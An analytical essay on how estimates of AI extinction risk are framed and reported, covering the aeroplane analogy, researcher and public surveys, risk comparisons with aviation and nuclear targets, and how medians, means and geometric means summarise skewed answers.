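Harari and colleagues chose the higher median and attributed it to more than 700 people, but they kept the words about disempowerment, which others dropped. Sundin quotes Max Tegmark writing in Time that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction". None of the three questions set a deadline, whereas an aeroplane passenger's risk covers only the next few hours.

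The third question gives the best support for "half", since 48% of 559 people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. More people answered this question, but the outcome is vaguer and the question assumes that someone builds the technology. The plane comparison also works with a lower figure than 10%, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. It would be accurate to say that half of the researchers who answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI put the chance at 5% or more.

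### Guesses and safety assessments

Aircraft engineers have to do much more than estimate the probability of a catastrophe. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how a manufacturer identifies the failures that could destroy an aircraft, works out how they could combine, and justifies its data and assumptions. The aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A calculation is generally not enough on its own, because the analysis is uncertain.

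AI Impacts told the researchers it surveyed that its questionnaire would take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He doubts that most respondents do "a careful risk analysis", as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports.

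Engineers' estimates can be unreliable too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, compared two nuclear plants built to the same design, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. The estimated chance that some events would damage the reactor core was 10 to 20 times higher at Callaway. The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) notes that four investigations of airliner accidents had raised questions about how the FAA certified aircraft. But engineers can check their estimates against component tests and millions of flights, while AI researchers have nothing comparable for extinction.

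Defenders of the aeroplane comparison can reply that the builder has the burden of proof. If an aircraft's engineers could only guess whether it would crash, no regulator would let it carry passengers. Harari and colleagues say much the same about medicines, which companies can't sell without rigorous safety checks. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The case for grounding the plane now rests on the lack of evidence that it is safe, so it would be just as strong without the 10% estimate.

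Some critics doubt that the researchers' answers are sincere or unbiased. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa makes the common charge that talk of danger is marketing, since AI experts gain from it and airlines don't. The respondents were anonymous, so each had little to gain from a high answer, though they could still have deceived themselves. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, observes that machine-learning researchers don't talk in public as if half of them saw a 10% chance of their work ending in catastrophe. Engineers who saw a 10% chance of an aircraft crashing would presumably try to stop it taking off.

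Sundin also objected in 2023 that there was no aeroplane to assess, and compared asking about superintelligence to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the systems that worry people most still don't exist. However, nobody can vouch for the safety of an aircraft that hasn't been designed either, and it is easier to change a drawing than a finished aircraft.

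Axios updated the comparison in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's post. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that there was a one-in-ten chance that "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe", and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. Unlike the earlier comparison, this version doesn't depend on a survey. It also answers Sundin, because it concerns an aircraft that Boeing hasn't built yet.

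But "the next generation of aircraft" introduces a new ambiguity. A whole fleet with only a one-in-ten chance of a single crash in ten years would be remarkably safe. The comparison is alarming only if readers picture every aircraft crashing at once, with everyone on board.

### Passengers, benefits and the dangers of staying put

Axios wrote that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". That is true of a healthy traveller, but a seriously ill patient might well accept that risk from a drug if it was likely to work and the disease was more dangerous than the drug.

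In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his argument on this difference. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Without superintelligence, he writes, 170,000 people die every day and other dangers to civilisation remain, whereas superintelligence might enable medicine to cure every disease and even ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they could expect about 1,400, the lifespan implied by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when:

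(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. With a 10% risk, success would need to add only about four and a half years.

The AI Impacts survey also showed that asking only about the crash is misleading, because it leaves out good outcomes. In answer to the third question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance to an "extremely good" outcome, twice the figure for an extremely bad one.

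Defenders of the aeroplane argument can accept that the ground is dangerous and still prefer a later flight. In Bostrom's own fuller model, the best choice is often a delay, usually of less than ten years, while safety research reduces the risk. Harari and colleagues also left room for an eventual flight, since they wanted to move at "whatever speed enables us to get this right".

The surgery comparison also raises moral objections. Patients risk their own lives, and other people survive if the operation fails. Bostrom's simple model averages over everyone, so it would also justify killing 97% of people today if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years. He also deliberately leaves out future generations.

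Unlike aeroplane passengers, most people exposed to the risks of AI are never asked whether they accept them. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay in New Scientist, argues that many people might use an AI system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping human control. They would get most of the benefit, while everyone shared the danger. This strengthens the aeroplane argument as a complaint about fairness but weakens it as practical advice, because a reader who rejects the risk can't escape it, and a company that refuses to build AI may only leave the field to its rivals. Harari and colleagues answer the objection that America would then lose to China by arguing that uncontrolled AI could itself cause the West to lose.

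### One in ten per decade and official safety targets

An aeroplane passenger's risk covers one flight, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. To compare them, suppose the risk of extinction is exactly 10% over the decade and the same in every year. If r is the yearly risk, humanity's chance of surviving all ten years is:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.9

so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. That is roughly 1 in 95 each year. Simply dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low, because ten yearly risks of 1% add up to only 9.6%: humanity can't die out in a later year if it has already died out in an earlier one. The constant rate is only a convenience. Hubinger considers existing models a low risk, so he presumably expects more of the danger in later years.

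Regulators set risk targets for different things. The FAA's limit of about one in a billion per flight hour applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit comes from a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems, divided among an assumed 100 types of failure.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of a prompt accidental death or of death from cancer. Kadak (2008), in lecture notes for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, converts these limits into yearly risks. Experts advising the NRC also discussed a separate goal for damage to the reactor core, but the agency declined to make it one of its fundamental goals.

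| Event | Target or estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | A failure that would kill several people, usually destroying the aircraft |
| Failure of any aircraft system | 1 in 10 million per hour | An accident caused by the aircraft's systems |
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 per year | Damage to one reactor's core, whether or not anyone dies |
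| Prompt death from a reactor accident | 1 in 2 million per year | The risk to an average person living within a mile |
| Cancer death from a reactor | 1 in 500,000 per year | The risk to an average person living within ten miles |
| Extinction, at 10% per decade | About 1 in 95 per year | The death of everyone |

The target for prompt deaths is the closest match, because extinction would also kill any given person. A yearly risk of 1 in 95 is about 21,000 times higher than that target. Even Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, if it covered a decade, would be 20 times higher. People who disagree strongly about AI could therefore agree that the risk may exceed what regulators allow from a reactor. But engineers use detailed analysis to try to show that a reactor meets its limit, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements.

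The choice of unit also affects how large a risk seems. In *Ice, Confusion, and the 38,000 Foot Crash*, a conference talk about an air accident, Means (2024) cites research that put the chance of dying on a given flight in 2018–2022 at 1 in 13.7 million. A 10% chance of a crash is about 1.4 million times higher. Someone would have to take almost 400 flights a day for ten years to run the same risk.

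The contrast is much smaller when risk is measured per hour. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1.2 in a million per hour, only 12 times the target for all of an aircraft's systems. Both calculations are correct, but the total over the decade is more useful to a listener because people fly for only hours at a time, whereas they would be exposed to a global danger continuously. The speaker does need to make clear that the figure covers ten years.

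### When comparisons inform and when they backfire

Much of the advice about comparing risks comes from industries that wanted to reassure people. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) advised managers of chemical plants on how to talk to their neighbours. It favoured comparing a risk with an official standard, with the same risk at another time, or with other estimates of it. It warned most strongly against comparing it with an unrelated risk, such as by telling residents that the plant is less dangerous than driving.

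Comparing the risk from a plant's emissions with the risk of driving can be numerically correct and still make nearby residents angry. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the residents never agreed to live with the emissions. Peter Sandman calls this anger "outrage" and thinks comparisons fail when only one of the two risks provokes it.

The evidence for the full ranking is weak. When Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the manual's sample comparisons in 1990, people's ratings didn't correlate with the manual's predictions. Sandman later conceded that research hadn't supported all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by the warning about the worst comparisons, especially for audiences already outraged. In the early tests, people imagined advising a manager who was about to address a calm community, so the results couldn't show how an angry community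 would react.

By this reasoning, LeCun's remark that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is a poor way to reassure people, because companies are building AI, whereas an asteroid is a natural hazard. The aeroplane argument avoids that mistake because it is meant to alarm, and it compares AI with a flight that people would also refuse. It conveys well how large a 10% chance of death is. But it also implies that experts have inspected the machine, that the trip is optional and that staying at home is safe.

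A comparison with an official standard carries fewer of these suggestions. A speaker could say, "One researcher's guess implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 95 that AI kills you and everyone else. The American limit for the risk of sudden death from living beside a nuclear reactor is 1 in 2 million." The speaker should keep the word "guess", because without it listeners may assume both numbers were calculated the same way.

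## What the public's own estimates are and how the question changes them

Comparisons with other risks can also change people's own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments, asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. When a follow-up survey asked the same sample again and included comparisons with other risks, the median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

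In the follow-up, people first saw the probabilities of ten events, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their estimates for extinction from any cause fell just as steeply, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

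The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could have lowered the answers. People asked for a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has just read about the newborn president may decide extinction must be even less likely. But the format could have had the same effect without any examples. People mostly see percentages in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and odds like "1 in a million" in talk about lotteries. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write "1%" in one format and "1 in a million" in the other.

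Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly dividing people into four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X". One group in each pair would see the examples first, with the chance of death from lightning written as 0.0003% for those using percentages. The institute has started a project on forecasting low probabilities, but nobody seems to have published this experiment for AI extinction.

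Neither median can yet be called the public's real belief. The median of 1 in 30 million is a hundred times smaller than a person's chance of dying from lightning, which is hard to reconcile with polls in which many people say extinction is likely. The 2% median may be too high because the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so anyone who wants to give a much lower estimate has to think of using decimals.

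### Averages and answers of 50%

Surveys that ask only for percentages also disagree. In an American survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A journalist could accurately report either that Americans most often put the risk at about 1% or that about half put it at 15% or more.

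The 15% is also three times the median estimate that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction this century from any cause. AI is only one possible cause, so the difference must come from the samples, the questions or inconsistent answers.

Some high answers may not be estimates. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people sometimes say "50%" when they mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea. If 80 people out of 100 say 1% and the other 20 say 50% because they don't know, the median is 1% but the mean is 10.8%, and 10 of those 10.8 percentage points come from the 20 who don't know.

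A "not sure" option gives a better answer to people who would otherwise say 50% because they don't know. When YouGov offered one in a question about AI and extinction in spring 2026, 18% chose it. A survey that requires a percentage records a forecast from these people too. Researchers can't discard every 50%, because some people do think extinction is as likely as not. They would have to ask what each person meant.

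### What pollsters asked in 2025 and 2026

Most pollsters ask people to choose from worded answers instead of giving a number. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026) each cover about 1,100 American citizens. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

Three other polls came out after Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

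| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which causes, up to three from a list, are "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose robots or AI; 55% chose nuclear war |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | How concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
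| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

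Between 16% and 73% of Americans appear to believe in the danger, depending on the row of the table (16%, 27%, 45%, 63% or 73%). These figures are compatible because questions about whether people are "concerned", whether the danger is "likely" and whether it is a "risk" measure different things.

Rethink Priorities points out that people asked how concerned they are about extinction may report how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Answers about concern and likelihood can differ widely. In April 2023, YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%, close enough that it is easy to mistake one for the other.

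People can also be concerned about AI without thinking about it much. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans that same month how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all.

How likely people say an AI catastrophe is depends on the question's deadline and answer options. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's 44% came from a question without a deadline, so it included anyone who expected a disaster in the distant future. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely", which suited people who merely didn't want to rule extinction out.

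"Moderate risk", like "non-negligible risk", has no agreed probability, and people may choose the phrase partly because of how much is at stake. Politico's 63% combines three answers, and only "almost certain", which 17% chose, clearly expresses a high probability.

The wording of the threat also matters. A person can be very concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival while thinking that humanity will almost certainly survive, so, unsurprisingly, more people were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll than in YouGov's. The "not sure" option accounts for part of the gap. If YouGov's undecided 18% had split like everyone else, its 45% would have been about 55%, still well below Quinnipiac's 73%.

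Quinnipiac's figure also doesn't show who respondents thought would be to blame. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may therefore have had human attackers in mind, whereas researchers who warn of extinction often mean AI that escapes human control.

Headline writers made the answers sound more emotional. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented Politico's result as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, though many of the 63% had only called the risk moderate. The title of Jain's report understates concern instead. The quarter of voters who "don't care" are those who thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among their top two issues, and they could still care about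 AI while putting the cost of living and healthcare first.

### Lists, causes and the order of questions

People are more likely to name AI as an extinction risk when a pollster lists it as an option. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, 17% of British people surveyed by YouGov picked it from a list. The comparison probably understates the effect, because most people in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents averaged about two. Perhaps people don't think of AI until they see it listed, or they worry about sounding silly if they suggest it themselves.

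Naming a cause can also make extinction seem more worrying than it does in general. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. Yet anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to worry that humanity will end. The AI researchers whose median estimate was higher for loss of control than for AI catastrophe in general may have made the same mistake. In early 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI that spring.

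Some changes to a survey have less effect. YouGov's first extinction poll, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, drew complaints because an earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". For its second poll, YouGov moved that question later, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share who were concerned stayed at 46%. So the alarming question alone didn't produce that figure, although YouGov made several changes at once, which could have cancelled each other out.

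### Before and after September 2026

Polls can measure a change in concern only by repeating the same question. YouGov's 45% from the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% from September came from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the warnings frightened millions of people. Comparing different questions can also suggest the opposite. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, so concern could seem to have fallen to 73% by September.

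YouGov's repeated polls on the end of the human race show that concern was already rising before Coxon posted. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs). It then rose to 37% in March 2025, 43% that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in spring 2026. A poll after September that found 50% might therefore reflect this earlier trend.

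Answers to a broader question have changed much less. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026.

A few comparisons extend into September. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. But people could become much more worried about extinction without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives.

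Another comparison is about extinction but starts much earlier, in 2023. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% that year to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals' concern may have risen before September, after it, or both.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports growing concern about AI and a similar political divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The divide was narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. A speaker who quotes only a national figure leaves out this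 difference, and the two groups may respond differently to the same warning.

In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll the same month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently think that these leaders believe their own warnings, but don't trust them to deal with the danger.

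### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the same people before and after a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Such a survey can show how an individual's estimate changes after hearing the arguments, which polls of separate samples can't. Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

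Kestin and Soares asked people at an event to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Approximate mean | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
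| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so a few people switching to the next range could move the median by 20 percentage points. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The effect was strongest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

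These people were far from typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. To measure how unusual they were, Kestin and Soares asked them before the talk whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% did. In a July 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of voters agreed. Among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did.

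The question may have pushed the estimates up as well. It told people to assume that governments won't restrain AI companies, and anyone who expects that they will should give a higher answer under that assumption. The answer ranges may also have mattered, because only two of the seven were below 20%, and the middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". A person with no idea could easily have picked the middle range, just as they could answer 50% in other surveys.

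The audience and the wording were the same before and after the event, so neither explains why estimates rose. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt social pressure after an hour with a speaker who believed in the danger, though their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and didn't test whether the change lasted. One of them was the speaker whose influence they were measuring.

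### What the surveys say about public belief

Between 2023 and spring 2026, 36–46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In summer 2026, about a quarter of voters called extinction from AI likely when asked without a deadline, but only 6% put AI among their top two political issues. Across the Western countries in a YouGov survey, 9–16% of people counted robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, compared with 53–65% for nuclear war.

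No survey justifies saying that "the public thinks there is an X% chance that AI will kill everyone". Median estimates range from 1 in 30 million to 15%, and even within one survey the most common answer can be far from the median. No one yet knows how much the warnings of September 2026 changed beliefs about extinction. The Quinnipiac and Politico results each support the claim that most Americans see a threat to human survival, provided that the writer prints the question beside the percentage.

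Many people probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on such an unfamiliar subject could produce "pseudo-opinions", and was running a qualitative study of how people thought about it. When people have no number in mind, the effect of a warning is hard to predict. A researcher's estimate of 10% would alarm someone who would have said 2%, but might mildly reassure someone who would have said 15%.

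## Reporting expert surveys whose answers are wide and skewed

The best-known evidence of what AI researchers think about the risk of catastrophe comes from a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals, and 2,778 replied. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

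Neither number shows how much the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the same 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. So about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more, and at least as many answered 0% or very close to it.

### Three accurate headlines

A newspaper could report this survey in at least three ways:

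- The typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of catastrophe.
- AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average.
- Over a third of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance.

Readers of the 5% headline may think experts broadly agree that the risk is small. The 16% headline makes the danger sound three times as large. "Over a third" suggests that a minority is worried, and readers may assume that everyone else sees almost no danger.

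The mean is so much higher than the median because the answers are skewed. The median is 5%, so no answer can be more than 5 percentage points below it, but a pessimist can answer 70% or 100%. Many readers take "on average" to mean "typically", which would be a mistake here because 53% of the researchers answered less than 10%.

The "over a third" figure in the headline is 38%, and comes from a different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes. On the extinction question, 47% answered 10% or more, so the headline should have said "nearly half". The choice of threshold matters too. Scientific American reported that half of the researchers gave a probability of 5% or more. Because the median was 5%, it could just as accurately have reported that half gave 5% or less.

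Even the difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" could matter, because people tend to give round numbers and many respondents probably answered exactly 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* uses both phrases for the same results.

### What changed with the wording

Grace and her colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each respondent one at random. Everyone also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. The means and respondent counts come from the preprint.

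| What researchers estimated | People | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

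Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean slightly, as it should. But the question about extremely bad outcomes produced the lowest mean, even though it assumes that someone builds the technology and seems to cover more kinds of disaster, both of which should raise the estimates above the others. One possible reason is that people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have made them reluctant to give 70% to one of them.

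Reporting only the median can also hide changes in researchers' answers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% both times.

A single summary can also hide that the same person is both hopeful and worried. In a 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

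### Median, mean and geometric mean

Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 19.2%, and the 70% answer alone accounts for 14 of those percentage points.

Forecasters sometimes use a third summary, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For n people with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the combined odds are:

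o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

and the combined probability is o/(1 + o). The five researchers' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33. Multiplied together they give about 0.00000031, whose fifth root is 0.0499, and 0.0499/1.0499 is about 4.8%.

The table shows what happens when one researcher changes their mind and the other four don't.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
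|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 5% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| The highest answer rises from 70% to 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| The middle answer rises from 5% to 10% | 10% | 20.2% | 5.5% |

When the most confident sceptic lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the geometric mean falls by three-quarters, the mean falls by only about 0.02 percentage points, and the median doesn't change.

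The median is the best choice for describing what a typical respondent thinks, but it gives no hint that somebody answered 70%.

The mean is more useful for some decisions. If one of the five researchers has the right probability and you have no idea which, your own probability of extinction should be the mean, 19.2%. A government therefore has good reason to pay attention to the worried minority even when the median is low. The weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes all respondents deserve equal trust, including those who gave the question little thought.

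The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose answers differ by orders of magnitude. It reflects the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001%, which the arithmetic mean almost ignores. It also responds consistently to evidence, so if all five researchers see the same evidence and double their odds, the combined odds double too. But tiny answers affect the result greatly, and people are bad at choosing between tiny probabilities. The method also fails if anyone answers 0%, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0% and others answered 100%, so nobody could calculate the geometric mean of their odds without first replacing those answers with less extreme ones.

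The median with some indication of the spread is usually enough for a general audience. A writer who prefers the mean should explain that a minority of high answers raises it.

### Who answered

With 1,321 answers, the usual margin of error on the survey's mean is only about 1.2 percentage points. A headline of "16%, plus or minus 1" would be statistically defensible, but many readers would take it to mean that researchers almost agree. The margin describes how precisely the survey estimated the mean, and it shrinks as more people reply, even if their answers differ widely.

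It also assumes that the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Only 15% of those invited took part, despite an offer of $50. If two-thirds of the others thought the risk was below 1%, the median for everyone invited would also be below 1%, and the replies alone couldn't show this.

Grace and her colleagues looked for signs of non-response bias by comparing 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, women 66% and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. The missing industry researchers probably didn't distort the median much, since those who did reply gave the same median as academics, 5%. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and researchers who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so more replies from them might have raised the overall median. These checks are reassuring,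 but they compare only careers and backgrounds, so they can't show whether people who found the subject silly were less likely to reply.

Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, but it is just as possible that people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

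The researchers may also have struggled with small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that seeing examples of rare events might have lowered their answers, as it did for the college graduates, though their training may make them less susceptible to this effect.

### Newer surveys

The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 it still said the results would come out soon.

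In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a larger survey to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 replies. The team deliberately didn't ask for the probability of extinction, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Instead they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and a further 4% named problems of aligning or controlling AI.

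Reporting this as "only 3% of AI researchers fear extinction" would be wrong, because somebody who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. But the result is a useful corrective to the 2023 survey. Nearly half of researchers answer 10% or more when asked for the probability of extinction, but very few raise the subject themselves when asked for their greatest worry.

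This survey also had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed replies from about 4% of the people they emailed.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent figures from a panel of 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026, the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The 10% doesn't show that the 5% from 2023 has doubled, because "catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, which most people could survive, and the panel is not a sample of the researchers who answered in 2023.

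Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe it. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post introducing the panel, after readers found an error in how it presented a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

### Experts and superforecasters

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants months to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 88 superforecasters and 74 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, specialists in nuclear or biological dangers, and 15 specialists in existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others. The long-range forecasts ran to 2100, too far off to score, so the organisers rewarded participants for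 predicting what others would say.

These were the results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* summarises them.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

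The AI experts' 3% from the tournament isn't directly comparable with the 5% from the 2023 survey, because the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive and didn't include permanent disempowerment.

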